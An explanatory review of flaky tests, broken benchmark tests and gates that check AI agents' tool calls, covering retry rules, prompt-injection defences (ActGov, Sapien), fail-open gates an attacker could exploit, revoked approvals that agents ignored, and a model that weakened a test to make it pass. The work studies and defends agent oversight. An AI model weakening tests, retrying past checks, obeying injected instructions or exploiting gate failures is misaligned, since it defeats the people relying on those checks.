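One test for the database HBase started a server, paused for two seconds and checked that the server was online. If the server took longer than that to respond, the test failed. The developers replaced the pause with code that waited up to three minutes for the server to respond.

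Test order matters when tests share state, meaning data that more than one of them can change. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Uber, where several tests set the same global variable to "Staging" or "Production" and then check a label that depends on it. When the tests run in parallel, one can overwrite the variable while another is still using it, and the other test then finds the wrong label.

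Li and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to repair flaky tests. Of the 197 repairs that Uber's developers accepted, 37% dealt with the scheduling of concurrent operations and 33% with collections that have no fixed order. The tests were written in Go, where a program may visit the entries in a table of keys and values in a different order each time, so a test that expects one order sometimes fails. Luo and colleagues found only one case of this kind. The languages probably explain part of the difference, since most of the Apache projects they studied used Java. The Uber figures also leave out every flaky test that the tool couldn't repair.

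These categories can overlap. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026), a study of SAP's HANA database, concludes that a single flaky test can have several causes. Whether a test is flaky can also depend on the project in which it runs. In *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues analysed 649 projects in OpenStack, a family of cloud-computing software, and found 1,105 tests that were flaky in some projects and stable in others. The main reasons were timing problems in the build system, inconsistent build settings and mismatched versions of the libraries the projects depend on.

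A flaky failure is sometimes caused by a fault in the program. In 24% of the fixes that Luo and colleagues studied, developers changed the program that the test was checking, and 94% of those changes fixed a real bug. So in more than a fifth of the cases, the flaky test had exposed a fault that appeared only on some runs.

### How common flaky tests are

Google's published figures for flaky tests differ greatly depending on what is counted. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that about 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. In another post, Google reports that about 63,000 of its 4.2 million tests, or 1.5%, had a flaky run in one week.

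The share of tests counted as flaky grows with the number of runs observed, so the gap between 16% and 1.5% doesn't have to mean that the tests improved. Suppose a test fails at random once in 1,000 runs and runs 50 times a week. The chance of at least one random failure is about 5% in a week and about 93% in a year. A figure for the share of flaky tests therefore needs a period or a number of runs, and Micco gives neither for the 16%.

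The share of failures attributed to flaky tests depends just as much on how failures are counted. Google told Luo and colleagues that flaky tests caused about 73,000 of its 1.6 million daily test failures, or 4.6%. Micco reports that 84% of the changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. A broken test can add to the first count on every run until someone repairs it, but it changes from passing to failing only once. The second figure is closer to what a developer faces when a test that passed yesterday fails today.

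Micco writes that developers quite commonly ignore legitimate failures in flaky tests because there are so many false alarms. False rejections can therefore lead to false passes, since a developer who has learned to distrust a test may override it when it correctly reports a failure.

*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) relies on data about rerun builds from GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically. Developers presumably rerun builds mostly when a failure looks suspicious, so a flaky rate measured among rerun builds doesn't apply to all builds. Rerun data also provides little information about builds that passed by luck, because developers rarely rerun a build that has passed.

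At Uber, Li and colleagues' tool received 1,115 reports of flaky tests over six months, from a shared codebase of more than 100 million lines. It ran each test up to 1,000 times and, if the test never failed, ran its whole group another 1,000 times. It reproduced a failure for 798 tests, or 71.6%, but not for the other 317. Some of those may have needed conditions that the reruns lacked, and others may have passed by chance. A test that fails at random once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 times in a row.

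### Flaky tests written by agents

Coding agents also write tests, which can then determine whether later changes are accepted. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compares 179,732 test files from changes that agents proposed with 24,941 from changes that people proposed. A program searched the Python files for code that often makes tests flaky, such as fixed pauses, random numbers, the current time, and file or network access. The resulting "candidate rate" was 0.435 for the agents and 0.301 for the people.

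A candidate may not be flaky. For example, a test that opens a file that never changes counts as a candidate even if its result never varies. The search can also miss flaky tests, because a test that depends on what another test left behind may contain nothing that marks it as a candidate. Jhanglani and colleagues planned to run 1,000 candidates from each group 100 times, which would have shown how many were flaky, but the paper reports no results from those runs.

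The rate of 0.435 is hard to interpret because the paper defines it both as the share of tests flagged and as the number of warning signs in a file. In the breakdown by type, random values or the current time appear in 5.2% of the agent group, file access in 4.6%, fixed pauses in 1.3% and network access in 0.2%. If these are shares of files, at most about 11% of the files have any warning sign, so the rate is probably an average count per file.

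The two groups may not be comparable either. The program recognised assertions in 16% of the agents' files but 7% of the people's, partly because it couldn't parse a common style of Python assertion. The people's files may therefore have contained less for it to search. The study is a reason to check agents' tests for random values and file access, but it is weak evidence that agents write more flaky tests than people do.

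Reading a test's code more carefully might not reveal whether the test is flaky. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to identify flaky tests from their code. The best combination of model and prompt did only slightly better than random guessing. The researchers also examined 50 flaky tests by hand and found that the code often lacked the information needed to classify them, for instance because the cause of the flakiness lay in a helper function defined elsewhere.

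Running a new test many times is more reliable, though slower. Luo and colleagues found that 78% of the flaky tests they studied were flaky when first written, so repeated runs at that stage could catch many of them. An engineer who commented on the Google (2016) post described running every new test repeatedly for a week before letting it block changes.

### The retry rule decides the verdict

Suppose a project has 500 tests, and each fails at random once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others. The chance that a correct change passes all of them is

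0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

A gate that requires every test to pass would therefore reject 39% of correct changes, even though each test is right 99.9% of the time. Micco describes a worse situation at Google, where an average project had about 1,000 tests and needed all of them to pass. At a flaky rate of 1.5%, about 15 would fail each time.

The usual remedy is to rerun failing tests. Under the most common rule, as Luo and colleagues describe it, a test is accepted if it passes on any attempt. Google's developers could mark a test as flaky, and it would then report a failure only after three failed runs in a row. Under this rule, random failures almost never block a correct change.

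But now suppose that a change contains a real defect that appears only with certain timing, and that one test catches it in 70% of runs. If the gate accepts any pass in three attempts, the defect gets past the test unless all three attempts fail:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

If the test must pass all three times, the chance is

0.3³ ≈ 0.03

The table compares these rules with a single run and with a majority vote. The middle column is for a gate that applies the same rule to all 500 tests.

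| Rule for each test | Correct change passes all 500 tests | Defect gets past the test that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| One run, must pass | 61% | 30% |
| Any pass in three runs | Over 99.99% | 66% |
| At least two passes in three runs | 99.9% | 22% |
| Three passes in three runs | 22% | 3% |

The code and the tests are the same in every row, so whoever chose the retry rule has largely decided whether a change with this defect goes ahead. That person may have been thinking only about false alarms. A majority vote does better than a single run on both counts here, but it needs at least two runs of every test, which would take more computing time than many projects could spare.

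More attempts make the lenient rule worse. According to Luo and colleagues, Google reran a failing test 10 times and labelled it flaky if any rerun passed. After a first failure caused by the defect above, the chance of at least one pass in 10 reruns is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so the test would nearly always be labelled flaky despite the real defect. A coding agent that may restart a failed build any number of times operates under the same rule without the limit of 10. The agent doesn't have to be gaming the tests, since restarting a build is an ordinary response to a failure that looks random.

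These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is often unrealistic. A machine that is overloaded on the first attempt may still be overloaded a minute later, and a test that fails only when it runs after a particular other test will fail again if the order stays the same. Retries then remove fewer false alarms than the table suggests and have less effect on the defect's chance of getting through. If all three attempts always gave the same result, every rule would let the defect through 30% of the time.

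Google also had a tool that removed very flaky tests from the gate and filed bug reports so that developers would fix them. Micco acknowledges that this could easily mask a real fault in the code. While a test is removed, the gate cannot stop a defect that only that test can catch.

The best solution is to repair the flaky test, but a repair can also make it useless. Li and colleagues describe a test at Uber that checks whether adding a record triggers an update. The update runs in the background and sometimes hasn't happened when the test ends. A language model that saw only the test's code first tried to delete the check, and then changed it to accept either one update or none. This version would pass 1,000 times in a row, but it would also pass if the program never sent the update. A repair tool with access to the relevant program code instead made the test wait for the update. Uber's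 developers declined 48% of the tool's proposed repairs, in some cases because the repair weakened the test. If an agent could approve such repairs to a test that its own changes must pass, it would also be deciding what the gate requires.

### When the agent is what varies

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that tests of AI agents can behave like flaky tests because the agent's own output varies. The operator needs to know about this variation, but a single verdict based on several runs doesn't show how often the agent succeeds. For example, a customer-service agent that handles a certain refund correctly in 70% of runs will pass 97% of the time under a rule that accepts any pass in three attempts, and 34% of the time under a rule that requires all three to pass.

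The operator could instead decide what success rate is good enough and run the agent until the evidence is clear. This is the idea behind Bhardwaj's proposed statistical verdicts. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario if the number of runs is fixed in advance. For 50 scenarios that is 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 each. Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough reduces the cost, but a company that updates its agent several times a day might still prefer a cheaper rule that provides less information.

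### Tests that are reliably wrong

Retrying can't help with a test that checks the wrong thing. Some of the best evidence about such tests comes from coding benchmarks, because auditors can compare the written task, the tests, a reference solution and many attempts by different models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source projects. The agent receives a description of a problem and must change the code, and tests it can't see determine whether it succeeded. People screened the tasks for faults before the benchmark's release in 2024.

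OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description did not mention.

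One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses another name fails before the tests check its behavior. Another task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, so a model can fix the described bug and still fail.

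OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of the 500 are faulty.

Models sometimes passed such tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning showed it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes, so the test partly measured whether the model had already seen the answer.

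OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, classed 200 of these as broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their review classed 249 as broken (34.1%).

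OpenAI describes four kinds of fault. Three can cause correct work to be rejected: tests that require details the description doesn't specify, descriptions that omit requirements the tests enforce, and descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth is a test that checks too little and so accepts incomplete work. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

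Both reviews therefore found more tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work, though this may partly reflect how OpenAI searched. Its initial filter selected tasks based on models' attempts and the reasons they failed. The filter may have missed tests that accept incomplete work, because a solution that wrongly passes doesn't leave an error message to investigate, as one that wrongly fails does. The engineers examined only the 286 tasks it selected, so such tests could be more common than either figure suggests.

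By either review, about a quarter of the tasks have faults that can cause correct work to be rejected. A model that failed all of these tasks would score at most about 77%, but the best score on the benchmark had reached 80.3%. Models must therefore have passed some of them, perhaps by following the project's conventions, guessing the required details or remembering the original solution.

An ordinary company's merge gate may not have the same 30% share of broken tests. OpenAI notes that developers often write tests to validate one specific change, and a benchmark then applies those tests to different solutions. In the original project, a developer who chose another function name would see the failure and could rename the function or correct the test. A gate is closer to a benchmark when the agent can't see the tests and nobody investigates its failures.

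### The same patch with different dependencies

Even a sound test depends on its environment, including the machine, the network and the library versions. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, examined how changes to parts of this environment affect old verdicts. They took 1,929 archived results from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that produces new versions of itself and compares them using test results, and reran each one six times on the same code changes, three times with ample computing power and three times with very little.

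Only two of the 1,929 had verdicts that varied across the six reruns, both on the same task. Another 23, or 1.2%, had the same verdict in every rerun, but it differed from the archived one. In seven of these cases, someone had since revised the list of required tests. Nine involved tests that fetch a web page, which failed because the reruns had no network access. The researchers couldn't explain the last seven differences, which disappeared on a second machine. When they rebuilt the stored software environments, 16 verdicts changed.

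These rates are low compared with Google's, but the archive covers only 200 tasks from a benchmark that people had already screened. The changed verdicts didn't affect which version of the agent came out best, because it had solved 100 tasks and the next best 87, a gap too large for a few errors to matter. The ranking of the system's three variants also stayed the same, but partly because of where the 23 disagreements fell. Seven changed verdicts on the right tasks could have put a different variant first.

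Ding and colleagues also tested a common precaution. Some benchmark operators cut off network access while tests run, for instance so that agents can't download the published solution. This can also block a library that an honest solution needs. Of the 281 accepted patches that the researchers could evaluate on SWE-Bench Pro, only 59 faced different conditions when the network was off, and all 59 still passed. If the patches are independent, zero rejections in 59 is compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 5%, because

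(1 − 0.0495)⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

To rule out a rate of 3%, they would have needed 99 such patches with no rejections.

A stricter version of the precaution did reject correct work. In this version, the grader provides only the libraries that the reference solution uses, stored in advance. The researchers reconstructed this setup for 11 tasks where the problem seemed likely to arise. The reference solution passed on all 11, but 6 of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted failed every time. All six passed once the researchers supplied the missing libraries. In one task, patches from three models each used a version of a small library that the reference solution didn't need.

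Ding and colleagues chose these tasks deliberately, so 6 in 15 isn't an estimate of how often this happens. A common way to check a gate is to confirm that the known correct solution passes and that doing nothing fails. These cases show that a gate can meet both conditions and still reject other correct solutions. Running the gate on several different solutions that people have accepted would be a better test.

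The archive may also contain mistaken rejections. The researchers reran 112 patches that the benchmark had officially rejected, and 9 of them passed every time. They didn't establish why, so it isn't clear whether the original rejection or the new verdict was wrong.

### From a wrong verdict to a harmful action

An operator would most like to know how often a wrong verdict leads to harm. Roughly,

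harmful changes = faulty changes proposed × share that pass × share that do damage before anyone stops them

The studies above provide some evidence about the middle term and almost none about the last. A patch that wrongly passes a benchmark doesn't go into anyone's software. Ding and colleagues did track how wrong verdicts affected a decision, but the decision was which version of an agent to rank first.

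Company records could show more, but false passes are hard to find in them. A false rejection blocks someone's work, which gives that person a reason to investigate. Luo and colleagues note that when all the tests pass, developers typically don't look at the results further. When a reader asked how many flaky tests were due to real faults, Google replied that it didn't keep an accurate count of how often flaky tests masked bugs.

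Another comment on the same post describes a false pass that did have consequences. The writer had worked at a Nokia factory in the late 1990s, where a badly calibrated camera caused a testing station to pass poor displays, which workers then assembled into phones. Nobody noticed the station's unusually high pass rate, since a station that passes everything gives no sign of trouble. The company found the fault only by doing a separate quality audit and examining the test data closely. To measure how often something similar happens with coding agents, a company would have to trace each serious failure back to the change that caused it and check what the tests reported when the gate let that change through.

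## Experiments with rule-based gates on agent actions

Company records rarely show what would have happened without a gate, but Reddy and colleagues could measure this for the simulated airline in τ²-Bench. Each of their gates accepts or rejects a tool call based on the tool's name, its arguments and the database. The gates run in a fixed order, and the first to reject a call returns the reason to the agent. The gates never write to the database or call a model.

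Such a gate can help only if the tool behind it would otherwise carry out the forbidden action. The shop's cancellation tool in τ²-Bench already checks that an order is pending and that the reason is valid, so an agent that breaks these rules gets an error and can try something else. The airline's cancellation tool makes no such checks. When Reddy and colleagues ran the airline tasks without gates, 78% of the failures left the database in the wrong state without an error from any tool, so the agent had no sign that anything had gone wrong.

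### Fifty airline tasks, with and without gates

Reddy and colleagues ran each of the 50 airline tasks five times with four gates and five times without. The agent was gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and a second model played the customer. Success rose from 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) without gates to 105 (42.0%) with them, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 21). They then repeated the comparison with 15 new runs per task, and the success rates were 30.8% without gates and 43.1% with them. Luck in individual runs is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but the repeat used the same tasks, so it doesn't show whether the gates would help on new ones.

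The gain came mainly from the 26 tasks in which at least one gate blocked an action. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. Agents also became more consistent, with the share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rising from 8% to 26%. In the task where the customer lies about the booking time, agents succeeded in all 16 runs with gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them.

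Even with gates, one task failed in all five runs, because the agent kept running into the same rejection.

The evidence for stronger models is weaker. With gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment. The gates intervened in 43 of the 250 runs, so this model still attempted actions that broke the rules. Three tasks in which the gates intervened went worse than they had without them. Models have improved a good deal since gpt-5.2, so such gates may now have less to catch.

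If the gates work by stopping violations that the tools would allow, they should add little elsewhere. Reddy and colleagues tested this in two places. On eight of the shop's tasks, successful runs fell from 40 of 64 without the gate to 37 with it. That difference could be chance, and a bug that blocked corrected requests explains much of it. They also tested the gate on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where bad calls usually produce errors. The gate never intervened in 200 tasks, so the difference between 52.5% success without it and 51.0% with it mostly reflects variation between runs.

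The size of the gain also depends on how often the tasks lead the agent to try to break a rule. In the same runs, the gain was 30 points on eight airline tasks chosen because they often did so. An operator whose customers rarely ask for forbidden things should expect a gain of much less than 12 points.

### How often each gate was right

Reddy and colleagues also audited each gate separately, counting a block as right if the answer key's sequence of actions didn't include the blocked call. The table covers the four gates from the main experiment and a fifth, for basic-economy tickets, that they tried but left out. The last column shows how success changed when they removed one gate from the set of five.

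| Gate | Blocks | Right | Share right | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only on permitted grounds | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The gates made 320 blocks in total, and 257 of them (80%) were right. An operator who saw only the total wouldn't know that the baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. At a real airline, each of those 40 errors could stop a customer from making a permitted change to their bags.

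The audit found that all 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct. If the blocks were independent, a gate whose blocks were wrong 2% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of getting all 161 right (0.98¹⁶¹ ≈ 0.04). But the same tasks came up repeatedly, so the 161 blocks cover far fewer distinct situations. The audit also examined only blocked calls, so a gate with a perfect score could still have allowed many forbidden cancellations.

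The standard for counting a block as correct is also lenient. If an agent tries to cancel a booking that the policy allows it to cancel but the customer wants to keep, the answer key won't include that cancellation, so blocking it counts as correct even though the gate has misapplied the rule.

Only the cancellation gate seems to have raised success, and changes of a few points could easily be due to chance. The passenger gate was right every time, but success was slightly higher without it. Blocking a forbidden change enforces the airline's rule, but the agent still has to work out what the customer can have instead.

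A larger experiment on τ²-Bench also shows that preventing violations doesn't necessarily help agents complete tasks. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules in Lean for the airline, the shop and a telephone company. They proved that the program applying the rules follows a formal definition of what the rules mean, but people still had to check that the rules matched the written policies. Five Qwen models then attempted 278 tasks each. Without the gate, they carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid. With it, they carried out none, but their task success didn't rise.

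| What the agent receives after a block | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No gate | 72.7% |
| The broken rule and a hint | 70.9% |
| Only that the call did not run | 68.9% |

The difference between the first two rows could be chance, but the drop to 68.9% probably isn't. There may have been no gain partly because the 33 forbidden calls occurred in only 28 of 1,390 runs, so even a perfect gate could have prevented few failures. By comparison, Reddy and colleagues' gates intervened in 83 of 250 runs.

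The last two rows also bear on a question Reddy and colleagues left open. Their gates gave the agent a reason for each rejection, so part of the gain might come from the advice rather than the block. In Sankar and colleagues' data, agents that received a hint later met the missing requirement and got the action accepted in 9.1% of cases, compared with 5.5% without one. But the two-point difference in completed tasks is too small to show how much the advice contributed.

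### When the gate itself crashes

When the code of one of Reddy and colleagues' gates crashes, the gate lets the call through. Engineers call this failing open. A gate that fails closed blocks the call instead. In a benchmark, the worst result of failing open is a lower score.

Sankar and colleagues designed their gate to fail closed, which takes more care than blocking calls when the program stops. Suppose a rule allows a payment unless the supplier is under fraud review, and the service that holds this information is down. If the code treats the missing answer as "no", the payment goes out even though nothing has visibly crashed. Their gate therefore distinguishes "false" from "error", and allows a call only if every relevant part of the rule produced an answer.

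In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 proposed actions are violations. If the gate crashes at random on 1% of the actions, failing open lets through one violation on average, while failing closed blocks an average of 99 valid actions. Failing open is the better default if one violation does less harm than 99 needless blocks.

But an attacker could also cause crashes deliberately. One who discovers that the gate can't read a certain date format could put that format into every forbidden call, and a gate that fails open would allow them all. A false alarm only inconveniences a developer, but the harm from a wrongly allowed call may be impossible to undo. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a filter to stop private data leaking through coding agents, gives the irreversibility of leaks as the reason to block whenever the filter's model takes more than ten seconds, returns an unreadable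 answer or can't be reached.

Blocking all of a robot's actions can itself be dangerous. The gate in *AuthGuard-R* (2026) rejects ordinary actions when its policy checker fails, but operators can authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or asking a person for help. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) also describes a system that halts by default, and acknowledges that halting may cause failures in time-critical work.

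One component's default can also cancel another's. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 open-source agent systems, including Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, which has an optional gate that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a security policy. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the gate returns "allow". Two later safeguards would block the call if a checker reported an error, but they never receive an error because the gate reports the failure as an ordinary approval. An engineer who read only those two safeguards would conclude that the system fails closed.

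### Conditions that code cannot evaluate

Code like Reddy and colleagues' can check a condition only when the action's arguments and the database contain the information needed to decide it. Code can't easily determine whether an account number came from the user or from a malicious email, or whether a summary is faithful to its source. Two recent systems have a language model answer such questions but limit the effects of its answers.

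*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the model only to sort facts into fixed categories, not to judge whether an action should go ahead. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, but the agent reads an email containing an instruction to pay a different account and proposes that payment. The model has to classify where the account number came from, choosing among six answers such as "explicit user target", "untrusted injected content" and "unknown". If it chooses "untrusted injected content", a fixed rule blocks the payment.

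A language model drafted the rules before the experiment, using descriptions of the tools and examples of normal tasks and attacks. A solver, a program that searches for combinations of values meeting stated conditions, looked for facts under which the rules would violate listed safety requirements. People then reviewed the rules, and the researchers froze them.

The researchers ran ActGov with four models on the test halves of AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo and at most 0.7% did on AgentDyn, compared with 3–11% without a defence. On AgentDyn, one model completed as many ordinary tasks with ActGov as without it, but DeepSeek-v4-pro's completion rate fell from 77% to 60%. With ActGov, that model avoided about 8 successful attacks per 100 attempts but completed about 17 fewer of every 100 ordinary tasks, which is a bad exchange unless attacks are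 common or very harmful.

The rules also transferred badly. With the rules made for AgentDojo, no attack succeeded on AgentDyn, but DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10% of the ordinary tasks, which is close to the result of a gate that rejects everything.

In ActGov's catalogue, a model supplies four kinds of fact directly: the role of an argument, its origin, whether the task calls for checking a bank balance, and whether calendar text belongs to the task. Several other facts are computed from these. If the model labels an attacker's account number "explicit user target", the code applies the correct rule to false information. Ray's theorem doesn't rule out this error either. The researchers measured completed tasks and successful attacks, but not how often the model chose the wrong category. The benchmarks' attacks also target the agent rather than the model's labelling, so an attacker who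 targeted the labelling might succeed more often.

In *Sapien*, a system from Google, a model writes a new policy for every task (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The model reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious email can't influence it while it writes the policy. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy sets requirements that code can check: the agent must first read the invoices, then make one payment to Acme for an amount that appears in them.

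If the task is "Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice", code can check that the agent read the file and that the email goes to Alice's address. Deciding whether the email is a faithful summary takes judgment, so the policy has a model answer that one yes-or-no question, and the model receives only the file and the email. Text hidden in the file might trick the model into answering yes. Alice would then get a misleading summary, but the email still couldn't go to anyone else.

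Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by assuming that an attacker controlled the agent completely and that every yes-or-no check was fooled. They then asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. For Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, they wrote attacks that misuse the tools and data each task needs.

| | AgentDojo, 949 attacks | Toolathlon, 212 attacks |
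|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 83–87% blocked | 32% blocked |
| Sapien's policies | 93–95% blocked | 65% blocked |

Agents under Sapien completed 1 to 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, depending on the model. Sapien's attack rates aren't directly comparable with ActGov's, which look better. ActGov's agents could ignore a malicious instruction on their own, and usually did even without a defence, whereas Sapien was tested on the assumption that agents always obey such instructions.

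The figures also measure only the fixed rules, because the yes-or-no checks in the test always say yes and so block nothing. More than 80% of the remaining attacks depended on meaning, usually because the harm lay in the content of a file or message that the agent was supposed to write. The experiment didn't measure how many of those a working check would stop.

Sapien relies on a model most heavily to write the policy, which no person reviews. One policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit, but not who should receive the money. Another blocked legitimate work because it required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury". People reviewed Zhang and colleagues' rules once, but those rules failed on unfamiliar tasks. Writing a policy for each task avoids that problem, but it means a model decides each time what the rule is.

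### A fact that changes after the check

Even a correct verdict based on correct facts can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. This hardly matters in the airline experiment, because only the agent changes the bookings. Muro's *After 'Allow'* gives an example in which an agent prepares a $42,000 payment to a supplier, and a gate finds everything in order and allows it. Three minutes later, the company places the supplier under fraud review. Two minutes after that, the queued payment goes out.

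A fact can change after an agent checks it but before the agent acts on it, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 AgentDojo tasks with at least two tool calls and found that this problem was possible in 56. They combined some pairs of calls into a single tool, which removed the agent's reasoning step between reading a fact and acting on it. This cut the average gap between the two from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. A change at a random moment is then much less likely to fall within the gap, but combining calls doesn't help when a payment waits five minutes in a queue.

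*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies approvals that are revoked while the agent is working. In three tasks from the original τ-bench, the account holder's approval was revoked just before the agent's first change to the database, and the models received no information about the revocation. Four of the five models made the change in all three tasks. The benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because it compares only the final databases.

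Whether checking again just before the write helps depends on how the system does it. In another experiment, the agent had to update a ticket stored in one service, with an approval stored in another. The ticket never changed. The table shows the results of revoking the approval at two different moments. Each combination gave the same result in all 15 runs.

| Final check | Revoked before the final check | Revoked between the check and the write |
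|---|---|---|
| None | Written | Written |
| Ticket's version, as part of the write | Written | Written |
| Approval and ticket, just before the write | Blocked | Written |
| Single-use permit, used up by the write | Blocked | Blocked |

The second row fails because it checks the wrong fact: the ticket is still at version 7, but the approval has gone. The third row checks the right facts and still leaves a moment in which one can change. If a single database holds both the approval and the ticket, it can close the gap by treating the comparison and the change as one indivisible step:

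update the ticket only if approval 3 is live AND the ticket is at version 7

Nothing can happen between the two halves of the step, so a revocation comes either before the step, which then fails, or after it, in which case the change was authorised when it was made. This implements Ferrando's second condition, and it would also stop the two simultaneous payments of 600 from both passing a limit of 1,000.

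When two services hold the facts, neither can stop the other's from changing. Santos-Grueiro therefore has the approval service issue a short-lived permit for a single change. The ticket service uses up the permit in the same step as the write. This narrows the gap but doesn't quite close it, because the permit remains valid until it expires even if someone revokes the approval. The operator therefore has to choose how many seconds a permit may outlast its approval.

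Conversely, an approval can still stand after the thing it covers has changed. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, describe a coding agent whose approved edit waited in a queue while another session saved a newer version of the file. Nobody had revoked the approval, so the edit ran and overwrote the newer work. In a controlled test, a check that compared the file's current version with the approved one blocked all 160 conflicting edits.

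Comparing versions can block too much, however. In some of Santos-Grueiro's tests, an approval applied to one version of a whole record, so a change to a field the agent had never read made the gate refuse the write. Muro's supplier could appoint a new chief executive or redesign its website without affecting the payment, but a single fraud flag should stop it. Someone at the company has to list the facts that must still hold when the payment is made, and decide what the gate should do if the fraud service doesn't respond then. An agent trying to finish its task is a poor choice to make that second decision.

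## Experiments with language models as judges of agent actions

Companies that rely on a judge to check their agents usually have no answer key, so they can't tell how often the judge is wrong. Im used the answer keys in τ²-Bench to compare a judge with other ways of marking the same conversations.

Two models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, played the agent in 50 airline tasks and 40 shop tasks. Each model attempted each task three times without gates and three times under each of three gate designs, which gives 2,160 conversations. Four evaluators marked all of them:

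- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with the answer key.
- A judge (GPT-4.1-mini) reads the conversation and the tool calls, and answers pass or fail.
- The same judge does this again with the company's policy in its prompt.
- A simple rule compares whether the answer key calls for any change to the database with whether one occurred.

Im and a colleague also labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict. For each one, they decided whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone.

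### A consistent judge that is often wrong

The judge marked every conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark passes | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Benchmark fails | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

A judge that passed everything without reading it would have agreed with the benchmark on 53.4% of conversations and repeated its verdict every time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this kind of empty agreement:

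κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two evaluators with these pass rates would agree on 53.1% of conversations by chance, so κ = (0.562 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531), or about 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In measurement research, an instrument is reliable if repeating a measurement gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. This judge is highly reliable, but its reliability does not show whether it is valid.

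Other judges show the same pattern. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. Two scored above 0.95 out of 1 for repeating their verdicts but strongly favoured answers in one position. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen that position half the time, but the worse of the two chose it about 69% of the time. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, judges of scientific claims kept their verdict in 94.5% of cases when an edit made no difference to the right answer. When an edit did change the right answer, they changed their verdict in only 31.9% of cases.

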